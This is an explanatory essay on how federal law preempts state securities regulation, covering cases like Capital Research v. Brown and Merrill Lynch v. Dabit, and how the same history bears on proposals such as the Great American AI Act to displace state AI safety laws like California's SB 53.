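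The order describes the customers Galvin was worried about. At one point, Robinhood's median customer was about 31 years old and had roughly $240 in the account, and about half of its customers were investing for the first time. Twenty-five customers who reported no investment experience had made 125,790 trades between them. Robinhood agreed that, for its Massachusetts customers, it would never again use confetti or other celebrations tied to how often they trade, and would drop features that mimic games of chance. It had already removed the digital confetti in March 2021, a few months after the original complaint. When a company runs one app for the whole country, one state's enforcement of its conduct rules may change the product for customers in every state.

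The order did not apply the fiduciary rule, however. It found that Robinhood had broken an older, vaguer rule requiring "high standards of commercial honor" and had failed to supervise its staff and systems properly. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied these violations. The order also states that it should not disqualify Robinhood from using exemptions such as Rule 506. Disqualification can matter more to a company than a fine. A Robinhood spokesperson stressed to InvestmentNews that the order did not find that the app's features had breached the fiduciary rule (*Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*). The rule survived the challenge, but the case never resolved whether a list of popular stocks counts as a recommendation, which would bring an app like Robinhood's under the rule.

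## Fraud: state enforcement actions and private lawsuits

Massachusetts could discipline Robinhood because Robinhood was a broker. A state's main remaining power over a company that issues a covered security, or over a large investment adviser, is to pursue fraud. For securities offerings, that power rests on section 18(c)(1) of the Securities Act, which was a single sentence in 1996 and covers only state officials. Congress left investors' fraud suits intact in 1996 by not mentioning them, then restricted them in 1998.

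### Who keeps power, and over what

The 1996 version of the clause, as reconstructed from the notes to the U.S. Code, began with the words "Consistent with this section". It preserved the jurisdiction of each state's securities commission, or equivalent office, to investigate and bring enforcement actions under that state's law. The actions had to involve securities and allege either "fraud or deceit" by anyone or unlawful conduct by a broker or dealer.

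The clause allows for other offices because states organize this work differently. New York has no securities commission, for instance, and its attorney general enforces the state's securities law. The clause does not list private investors.

The clause lets states "retain" jurisdiction, so it gives them no power beyond what state law already provides. But each state can use its own definition of fraud, which may be broad. California, for example, makes it unlawful to sell a security through an untrue statement of a material fact or a misleading omission. One California trial judge thought the clause saved only common-law fraud, in which the victim must prove an intent to deceive. An appeals court rejected that reading in a footnote.

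The clause covers fraud by anyone, including issuers, advisers, promoters and brokers, but it covers other unlawful conduct only by brokers and dealers. For example, several states recently investigated major brokerage firms that had charged minimum commissions as high as $95 on small trades, and won about $27 million for customers. A state can treat such a charge as unreasonable, and therefore unlawful, even if the firm disclosed it. But if an issuer of covered securities breaks a state rule without deceiving anyone, the clause does not help the state, which has to show that its rule falls outside the act's three prohibitions.

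The clause originally let states pursue unlawful conduct by brokers and dealers. In 2012 Congress extended it to funding portals, the websites through which companies sell crowdfunded shares, and to issuers in crowdfunding transactions. A state may therefore act against a bakery that breaks a state rule while crowdfunding, without having to prove fraud, although it has no such express power over a company listed in New York.

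### Fraud enforcement and control of disclosure

The clause's opening words, "Consistent with this section", tie it to the prohibitions it qualifies. One of these prohibitions prevents states from putting conditions on the use of an issuer's offering documents. The two provisions are in tension, because a successful fraud case over a prospectus may well end in an order restricting its use.

The conferees tried to settle the matter in their statement in the Congressional Record. States kept their fraud laws, but they could not regulate offerings by "commenting on and/or imposing requirements on the contents of prospectuses", either before a document was in use or afterward. If the restriction had covered only the period before use, a regulator who had lost the right to review a prospectus could have waited until the fund began selling, complained about a missing paragraph, and obtained the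 edit it would previously have required during review.

The Senate committee similarly expected states to police conduct without resuming review of exempt prospectuses. The House committee gave states slightly more latitude. Its examples of a proper state case included fraudulent financial data and a prospectus that omitted the promoters' previous convictions for securities fraud. A state may therefore sometimes punish a company for what it failed to disclose. Cases are harder to judge when a company has disclosed something and the state thinks it should have disclosed more.

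### *Capital Research v. Brown*

California brought such a case against the companies behind American Funds, a group of 29 mutual funds with about $600 billion in assets. Capital Research and Management managed the funds. An affiliated distributor sold their shares through more than 2,000 outside brokerages and paid extra to about 100 of the brokerages that sold the most.

The companies said these payments helped cover the cost of training brokers' salespeople. The state's attorney general called them "shelf-space" agreements, in which a fund group pays a brokerage for better access to its sales force. An investor whose broker recommends a fund would probably want to know about such a payment.

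The companies had disclosed some of this. According to the prospectus, the distributor might pay dealers or sponsor meetings for them. A longer supplementary document added that the payments went to the top 100 dealers and depended mainly on their sales. But the attorney general alleged that most of the agreements were oral, with terms that the documents did not accurately or fully disclose. He sought penalties, restitution and an injunction.

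The companies replied that the state was challenging the adequacy of a prospectus, which the 1996 act barred it from doing. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case. The California Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal in *Capital Research & Management Co. v. Brown* (Vogel, 2007).

She accepted part of the companies' argument. The lawsuit would at least indirectly impose conditions on the use of offering documents, so the prohibition covered it. But the savings clause still allowed the lawsuit, because a state officer with the functions of a securities commission had brought an enforcement action under California law over alleged fraud in the sale of covered securities. In her view, the state could not sue the fund to make it change its documents, but it could sue the distributor and the adviser to make them disclose their own oral agreements, even if the fund rewrote its prospectus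 as a result.

Vogel's best argument was that the companies never explained what the savings clause would permit if not this. Her distinction between a fund and the firms that run it is less convincing. A mutual fund acts through its adviser and distributor, and the prospectus is the natural place to tell investors about payments to brokers, so suing the distributor could have much the same effect as suing the fund. The distinction may also limit the states too much, because the House committee whose report she quoted thought a fraud judgment could restrict the prospectus itself.

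The allegation of concealment is a firmer basis for the ruling. Vogel emphasized the allegation that the companies had deliberately hidden the agreements from investors and the funds' own directors. If the attorney general had complained only that a fully disclosed payment should have been disclosed more prominently, his suit would have looked much more like regulation.

Other courts reached similar results. Vogel cited unpublished decisions from Kentucky and Massachusetts. Later in 2007, *People v. Edward D. Jones & Co* (Robie, 2007) revived California's case against a brokerage that had received shelf-space payments. According to Courthouse News, the state accused Edward Jones of failing to disclose $300 million it had received since 2000 for promoting seven groups of funds. That case was easier because the defendant was a broker dealing with its own customers, and the conferees had named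 misleading customers as conduct states could still police.

California had the right to sue American Funds, but it dropped the suit in February 2008 without proving that the company had deceived anyone. InvestmentNews' *Suit against American Funds dropped* (2008) quoted a broker who was delighted that "the good guys" had won.

### New York and the stock analysts

The parties settled the largest state-led fraud case since the act, so no court had to decide whether the savings clause covered it. The case concerned research that brokerage firms published on companies' shares. The firms' investment banking departments earned fees by helping those same companies sell shares and arrange mergers, so an analyst who rated a company poorly could lose the firm a client.

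Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated Merrill Lynch under the Martin Act, a 1921 state law that let him prove securities fraud without proving intent. In April 2002 he released emails in which analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. The next month Merrill agreed to pay $100 million and separate its analysts from its investment bankers, according to *Massive Investment Banking Settlement*, an account on a securities lawyer's website.

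The investigation soon spread to other large firms and regulators. Alabama was one of ten lead states that worked with the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), according to the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). On 28 April 2003 the regulators announced a final settlement with ten firms. The sums below come from the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003).

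| Purpose of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalties | $487.5 million |
| Disgorgement, or giving up improper gains | $387.5 million |
| Independent research for investors | $432.5 million |
| Investor education | $80 million |
| Total | $1,387.5 million |

Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, at $400 million. Merrill's $200 million share seems to include the $100 million it had agreed to pay the year before.

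The firms also agreed to insulate their research departments from their bankers and to give customers research from independent firms when encouraging them to buy shares. Independent consultants would choose that research, and each consultant had to be acceptable to New York's attorney general as well as to SEC staff and the industry's regulators (SEC, 2003). According to PBS (2003), the firms also gave up "spinning", or allocating shares in sought-after public offerings to executives whose companies might become banking clients. The SEC testified that the settlement's structural reforms were in many ways more significant than the money.

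These terms went well beyond an order to stop deceiving people, since fraud statutes do not normally regulate how a firm organizes its departments. The terms still seem compatible with the 1996 act. The act protects documents prepared by or for the issuer, and an analyst's report is not usually one of those. Section 103 bars state rules on certain subjects, such as capital, but analysts' conflicts of interest are not among them. Because the SEC took part, the firms also had little reason to argue that the states had intruded on federal authority.

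### Whether state settlements make national policy

Stephen Cutler, the SEC's enforcement director, raised that worry in a speech at a law school symposium while the settlement awaited final approval. *Remarks of Stephen M. Cutler* (2003) points out that a securities firm can lose its license over a fraud charge, so a firm facing that risk will accept almost any change in its conduct to settle. That gives a state the leverage "to effect rule changes through enforcement". Cutler thought this conflicted with the 1996 act, because Congress had meant the federal government to set policy for national markets and had warned states against doing indirectly what they could no longer do directly.

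The practical concern is fair. A national brokerage cannot sensibly run separate research departments for New York customers and everyone else, so one state's terms may bind the firm everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say in electing Spitzer. A federal agency that wanted the same rule would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments on it.

Cutler's legal point is weaker. The act bars indirect state action on registration, offering documents and the merits of an offering, not every state action with national effects. The conferees expressly left brokers' sales practices to the states. Cutler, speaking for himself rather than the SEC, proposed no new limit on the states' powers but asked them to consult the SEC when a case touched federal policy.

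The states replied that federal regulators had not acted, and Spitzer argued that the SEC and the industry's own regulators had known about analysts' conflicts and done little. He was mostly right about enforcement but less so about rules. NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had already proposed restrictions on analysts in February 2002, two months before Spitzer released the emails. In July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted investment bankers' role in supervising analysts and evaluating their pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. New York probably did not invent these reforms, but the evidence it exposed made them urgent.

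Cutler himself conceded that the SEC would never have enough staff to investigate every fraud, and that aggressive state enforcement "may motivate federal regulators, like me, to respond more quickly". Some members of Congress were less tolerant of state enforcement. In 2003 Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a House bill to limit the conduct rules states could impose on brokers through settlements, but it did not become law.

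The argument over federal inaction has revived. SEC actions against public companies fell by 71 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). The drop does not prove neglect, since the SEC may have changed its priorities or found fewer violations. The agency says its enforcement program focuses on serious misconduct and individual wrongdoers (SEC, 2026). But if federal enforcement against large companies stays this low, state fraud powers will matter more.

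### How much the states enforce

NASAA surveys its members each year on the cases they bring. The latest results are in its *Enforcement Statistics* (2026), and the earlier ones are in its announcements (NASAA 2024, 2025).

| Year of data | Investigations | Enforcement actions | Restitution and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,768 | 1,186 | More than $333 million |
| 2024 | 8,833 | 1,183 | More than $259 million |
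| 2025 | 9,044 | 1,036 | More than $820 million |

The 2025 total consisted of more than $437 million in restitution to investors and more than $383 million in fines. Courts sentenced defendants in the states' criminal cases to a combined 350 years in prison. The monetary total more than tripled from the year before while the number of actions fell by about 12 percent, which suggests that a few large cases account for much of the increase.

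States also use licensing. In 2023 they revoked the licenses of 31 individuals and 21 firms, and barred another 72 individuals and 14 firms from the industry. In 2024 they suspended or put conditions on the licenses of 100 individuals and 31 firms. The threat of refusing a license may matter more than these sanctions. Applicants withdrew more than 4,600 license applications in 2024 before a state had taken formal action, though some surely withdrew for other reasons.

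Actions naming brokers rose 66 percent to 143 in 2025, according to *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026). Part of the increase was a recovery, because the number had dropped from 103 in 2023 to 86 in 2024.

The SEC brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026 and won orders for $1.095 billion. A court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in a separate case, which leaves about $860 million, close to what the states obtained in 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and so do the cases. Many state actions concern small local frauds by people who have never held a license. In 2024, states brought 464 actions against unregistered firms and individuals and 311 against licensed brokers, advisers and their representatives.

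These figures show that states remained active enforcers decades after losing most of their registration powers. However, NASAA does not separate frauds in covered securities from the rest, so it is unclear how much of this work depends on the savings clause in section 18(c)(1). A state could prosecute an unregistered local Ponzi scheme, for example, without that clause.

### Why Congress returned to private suits

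The 1996 clause did not preserve investors' private lawsuits, but the act's prohibitions did not bar them either. A federal court in New York held in 2001 that the prohibitions did not expressly preempt ordinary fraud claims under state law. The House committee had also written that it did not intend to "alter, limit, expand, or otherwise affect in any way" state law on fraud, including judge-made common law.

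By then Congress had restricted fraud suits in federal court. Because it thought many shareholder class actions were frivolous, it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over President Clinton's veto. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid the expense of defending it. The act required plaintiffs to set out more detailed evidence of fraud at the start, and generally stopped them from demanding a company's internal documents until a judge had ruled on whether to dismiss the case. It also protected companies' predictions about their own performance if the predictions came with meaningful warnings.

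None of this applied to claims under state law in state courts, and lawyers began taking more cases there. *Securities Litigation Reform* (Shorter 1998), a report for Congress, collects the evidence. National Economic Research Associates, a consulting firm, counted 79 securities class actions in state courts in the first ten months of 1996, up from 48 in the same period of 1995. Joseph Grundfest and Michael Perino of Stanford Law School found that the total number of suits, federal and state together, had barely changed by mid-1997, but that many had moved to state courts. Before the 1995 law, most state class actions involved companies whose shares were not publicly traded, while afterward the vast majority involved shares traded on national markets.

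Companies also complained that the threat of state lawsuits still kept them from speaking freely about the future. In April 1997, 181 technology companies told Thomas Bliley, the chairman of the House Committee on Commerce, in a letter that they were withholding forecasts because state courts did not generally offer the new protection. In a survey of several hundred companies backed by venture capital, 60 percent said they were still reluctant to make such statements for fear of state lawsuits. Companies that wanted fewer lawsuits had an interest in answering that way, but state courts did generally offer less protection.

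This was good evidence that plaintiffs were avoiding the 1995 law, but not that their claims were frivolous, since the counts did not separate weak cases from strong ones. Opponents also thought it was too early to extend a law that federal courts were still interpreting. Shorter had some sympathy for that view, though he thought the protection for forecasts could be extended with less risk to defrauded investors. The SEC shared the opponents' worry until March 1998, when the Senate sponsors promised to state in the legislative record that the 1995 law had not raised the standard plaintiffs had to meet. The White House also came to support the bill.

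### What SLUSA bars and what it saves

In autumn 1998, Congress passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA). It bars private class actions that rely on state law and allege a misrepresentation, a misleading omission or a deceptive scheme "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a covered security. The bar applies in both state and federal courts. If plaintiffs file such a case in state court, the defendant may move it to federal court, which must dismiss it.

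SLUSA treats any suit for damages on behalf of more than 50 people as a class action if their common questions predominate. The definition also includes suits by named plaintiffs on behalf of unnamed others, whatever the size of the group. SLUSA's definition of covered securities includes only two of the classes in the 1996 act, listed securities and those issued by registered investment companies. Private placements under Rule 506 are therefore covered securities for registration purposes but not for SLUSA.

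Suppose the Ohio toolmaker from the earlier example lies about its profits, and thousands of shareholders lose money. The table shows who could sue it under Ohio's fraud law after each statute took effect.

| Who brings the case | After the 1996 act | After SLUSA |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's securities regulator | Allowed | Allowed |
| One shareholder suing alone | Allowed | Allowed |
| A class of shareholders | Allowed | Barred, though the class may sue under federal law |
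| A class, if the toolmaker had instead sold unlisted shares under Rule 506 | Allowed | Allowed |

SLUSA's new savings clause preserves state securities regulators' jurisdiction to investigate and bring enforcement actions. It omits the 1996 law's references to fraud and to consistency with the section. The broader wording makes sense because SLUSA restricts only private parties. States and their pension plans may also sue as investors, on their own behalf or in a class made up only of other named public bodies that have agreed to join.

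Shareholders, too, may still bring certain class actions under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, such as suits over what directors told them before a merger vote. The SEC had asked for this exception, which mainly protects the role of Delaware's courts in corporate law.

### The Supreme Court on SLUSA's reach

The first major case on the meaning of "in connection with" came out of the same analyst scandal. Shadi Dabit, a former Merrill Lynch broker, sued the firm under Oklahoma law on behalf of brokers who had relied on its research. He claimed that misleading ratings had led them and their clients to hold shares they would otherwise have sold. The brokers lost money on their own shares and lost commissions when unhappy clients left.

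Federal law offered no damages to people who had only held their shares, because in 1975 the Supreme Court had limited private suits under the main federal antifraud rule to investors who had bought or sold securities. Dabit therefore argued that SLUSA did not apply to his claim, which concerned holding shares rather than trading them.

In *Merrill Lynch v. Dabit* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against Dabit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that SLUSA applies if the alleged fraud coincides with a securities transaction, whether by the plaintiff or by someone else. Merrill's alleged scheme met that test because it inflated the price at which other people traded. SLUSA therefore barred the class action under state law, even though the class had no private claim under federal law.

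Stevens noted that the statute had not abolished the underlying state claim, which an investor could still bring alone or in a group of no more than 50. That right is worth very little to someone who lost $3,000 by holding a stock too long, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim could recover. Many such investors depend on regulators to recover anything for them.

The Court found a limit in *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014). Allen Stanford had run a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme through an Antiguan bank that sold certificates of deposit. The certificates were not covered securities, but the bank's salespeople told customers that the bank put their money into safe, easily sold investments, including securities traded on national markets. Investors brought state-law class actions against law firms and others they accused of helping Stanford. State law mattered because the Court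 had held in 1994 that the main federal antifraud rule did not let private investors sue people who merely aided a fraud.

The defendants argued that the false claims about the bank's portfolio connected the fraud to covered securities. The Court disagreed, seven to two. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that such a connection requires a misrepresentation that is material to a decision by someone other than the fraudster to buy or sell a covered security. Stanford's customers had bought certificates of deposit, which were not covered, and only his bank was supposed to buy covered securities.

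Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in dissent that this reading might also weaken the SEC, since the federal antifraud provision contains the same phrase. Breyer replied that the certificates were securities, so the SEC could still pursue frauds like Stanford's. Breyer's reading seems better, because under the defendants' theory a swindler could have blocked state class actions by adding a false sentence about owning listed shares. The Sixth Circuit refused to allow a very similar result in *Earthboard*.

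*Cyan v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018) concerned which court could hear a case, not which law applied. Three pension funds had bought shares in Cyan, a telecommunications company, in its initial public offering. When the price fell, they brought a class action in a California state court, alleging false statements in the offering documents. They sued only under the federal Securities Act of 1933, which has always let investors sue in state court and has long barred defendants from moving such cases to federal court.

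Cyan argued that SLUSA had ended that choice for large class actions over listed shares. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the argument because SLUSA barred class actions based on state law, and these plaintiffs had made no state-law claim. Defendants also could not move such a case to federal court. Congress might well have wanted to send every large securities class action there, but it had not written that into the statute. Many companies have since required in their charters that shareholders bring these claims in federal court, which Delaware's supreme court approved in 2020.

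### What a later Congress can take away

Congress gave private plaintiffs no express protection in 1996, and the House committee's promise to leave fraud law alone lasted two years. Neither a committee report nor a savings clause can bind a later Congress. Stricter federal rules adopted in 1995 had made state courts more attractive to plaintiffs, and as lawsuits shifted there, companies asked Congress to close off that option. An AI bill that saved only enforcement by state officials could leave private suits open to later preemption in the same way.

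In 1998, Congress renewed state officials' powers in the same statute that restricted investors' lawsuits, but state officials have no permanent guarantee either. In October 2025, NASAA publicized an appeal by 28 academics asking Congress to reject parts of the Responsible Financial Innovation Act, a bill on digital assets. The academics warned that those provisions would undermine state regulators' ability to combat fraud, the power Congress had been most careful to preserve in 1996.

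## State AI laws and the federal proposals to displace them

A bill that displaces state AI laws has to define which laws it covers. Some state laws govern the companies that train the most capable models, and others govern businesses that use AI in decisions about people or offer chatbots to the public. Many older consumer and fraud laws also apply to AI without mentioning it. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have suspended nearly all state laws written specifically for AI. By July 2026 the main House bill targeted only a handful of safety laws, and in November its Democratic sponsor moved to let stricter state laws stand.

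### Safety laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which under the statutory definition reproduced by CounselStack covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

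The largest developers must publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the plan must cover, among other things, how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, responds to incidents, and protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents.

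Like the Securities Act of 1933, SB 53 relies on disclosure. It sets no level of safety that a model must reach, and no official has to approve a company's plan before the company releases a model. Bullock (2026), who researches AI law, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a minimal plan in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make it match the detail its competitors provide. Securities lawyers would recognize this result. Bullock still thinks a light first law was the right choice.

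New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law closely. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the program. Unlike California, New York gave its regulator some power to write rules, which could eventually raise the standard of the published frameworks.

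| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general |
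| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the act gives no agency explicit authority to define either. Because the AI company picks and pays its auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible.

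### Decisions about people, chatbots and general law

In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known law on AI in decisions about people. It required developers and deployers (the businesses that use an AI system) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in matters such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law and, before it took effect, replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which Bullock calls less onerous and friendlier to business. The replacement covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist consequential decisions about individuals. It still places duties on developers, including some who build only a component of such a system.

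Texas took a different approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026. The act bans certain purposes instead of regulating a type of decision. For example, Bullock notes that it forbids building AI for the purpose of generating unlawful deepfakes or sexual images of children. The attorney general enforces the act but must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, and can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

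States have also passed laws on chatbots, many of them to protect children. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is typical in regulating the operator, meaning whoever makes the service available to the public. An operator must disclose certain information to users, have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and offer account and privacy tools. The act expressly provides that merely supplying the underlying model does not make a company liable for the operator's violations.

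Two California statutes don't fit neatly into these groups, but a sponsor of federal preemption has named both as targets. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post a summary of the data they used to train a model. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark images, audio and video as AI-generated.

Most state law that applies to AI was written for other purposes. A state can use its consumer protection statute against a company that lies about what its chatbot does, and its securities fraud law against a promoter who falsely claims to use AI to trade. Civil rights, contract, privacy and product liability law apply too. On their face, nearly all the federal proposals would leave these laws in place, so most of the argument has been about laws that mention AI.

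### The moratorium, the executive order and the White House framework

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Laws that treated AI like any other technology were exempt. A later Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Bullock describes the moratorium as preempting all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replacing them with "essentially nothing". The ban would have covered Colorado's original law and any frontier safety law passed during those ten years, such as SB 53, which was not yet law. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision.

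President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state rules under their existing powers.

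The order did not repeal or suspend any state law, and it put no new duty on AI companies. A president cannot preempt state law just by ordering it. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or an agency rule that a statute authorizes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since that December and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about the president, but agencies can sometimes displace state law. The SEC did so for Tier 2 of Regulation A, but only because Congress had told it to define a term that controlled preemption. No AI statute yet gives an agency a similar power.

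The order also asked Trump's advisers to recommend legislation, and the White House published its framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep:

- laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud;
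- zoning authority over AI infrastructure such as data centers;
- decisions about their own use of AI, for example in policing and public schools.

States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. In 1996 the congressional conferees justified federal control of mutual funds in similar terms, calling them "inherently national in nature". But Congress had been regulating mutual funds since 1940, whereas the White House was asking it to end state regulation of AI development before the federal standard had been written.

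### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that Congress needed to act. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work but argued that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines."

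The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." In exchange, it would have imposed federal duties modeled on the state ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Some of the language came almost word for word from SB 53.

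The federal version also added provisions that the state laws lacked. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the published plans, which would address the xAI problem. Each large developer would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to assess whether its precautions were good enough. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million.

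The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) separates the state laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would preempt. The three frontier safety laws are in the first group, because their main requirements would continue as federal law and state attorneys general could enforce them. AB 2013 and part of SB 942 are in the second group and would have no mandatory federal equivalent. Roll Call found that the bill does not make this distinction. The difference would still matter to developers, who would have to publish a safety plan but could stop summarizing their training data. In both cases, a state would lose its own statute and the power to amend it.

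Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn the minimum standards states had set into a federal maximum. Bullock shared this concern. He thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that it would still do more harm than good if passed. His main reason was that it would block laws states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models become more dangerous and the first state statutes start to look inadequate.

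### The dispute over "model development"

The draft's supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws it would override. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* concluded that the draft largely preserved state authority over deployment and consumer applications, while Bullock called the draft's preemption sweeping.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The definition also included fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. Bullock's argument depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase no existing preemption statute uses. It is narrower than "relating to", which could cover any law that refers to AI. But he thinks it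 is broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal spam email law, under which courts consider only what a state law explicitly names.

Courts tend to judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law prohibited states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Bullock argued that, by the same reasoning, a court would probably strike down a state AI law that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law was written as a regulation of deployment. He thought the draft would almost certainly preempt TRAIGA, AB 2013, Colorado's SB 26-189 and some of California's privacy regulations. He was less sure about chatbot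 laws such as Idaho's.

The newsletter essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that Bullock leaves out the word "model". He quotes the clause in full but then repeatedly describes it as covering "AI development". The draft defines a model as a set of weights and separately defines AI as a system. A few companies produce dozens of significant models a year, while businesses and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of systems on top of them. A company that turns another firm's model into a hiring tool is a developer under Colorado's law, but under the draft it is only using a model someone else has already deployed. The draft also expressly preserves state law on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the offering and use of products built on one.

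The reply is mostly right about the statutes Bullock named. An Idaho operator can meet its duties with disclosures, filters, parental controls and human review, and many operators have no model of their own to retrain. Texas's attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Colorado's law might no longer apply to a few model developers, but most of the companies it regulates don't train models. The reply concedes that the draft would probably preempt AB 2013's rules on training data and the California privacy regulation for businesses that use personal information to train decision-making technology.

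However, Trahan's own office read the draft slightly more broadly than the reply does. It listed part of SB 942 as preempted, and that law's requirement to mark AI-generated content applies to services the public already uses. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's language could preempt several state laws on developers, including the three frontier safety laws.

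Bullock's functional test would matter most for laws that states have not passed yet. A state might, for example, prohibit anyone from offering a downloadable model that can explain how to make a nerve agent. A company could not filter the answers of a model running on other people's computers, so it would have to train the model differently or withhold it. The draft, read literally, would save this law because the law regulates an offering made upon deployment. A judge applying *National Meat* might instead strike it down as a command about training.

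The 1996 act dealt with the same problem more explicitly by barring states from regulating the contents of a prospectus "directly or indirectly". Even so, it took an appeal to establish that California could sue the companies behind American Funds. The draft's operative clause did not mention indirect regulation, so judges would have had to decide how broadly to interpret "specifically". The sponsors could have settled much of the argument by listing the laws they meant, and Bullock had asked for a clarifying amendment.

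### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the draft. The plan calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states first work out common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation. Once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." States would keep authority over other subjects, such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education.

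The federal duties would include risk evaluations, published frameworks, annual audits, incident reports, security for model weights, and whistleblower protection. The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also opposed blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

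OpenAI's 2026 request, which tied preemption to a federal replacement and limited it to frontier safety, was narrower than the one it made in March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported that the company had urged the federal government to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", at a time when state legislatures had 781 AI bills pending.

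The limit still leaves more state laws open to preemption than it seems to, because OpenAI defines the preempted field by the risk a law addresses rather than by what the law requires. A state law that made developers pay for the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack would address one of those risks, even though it required no report or audit. Whether the federal bill preempted that law would depend on how Congress wrote OpenAI's other principle, on liability, into the bill.

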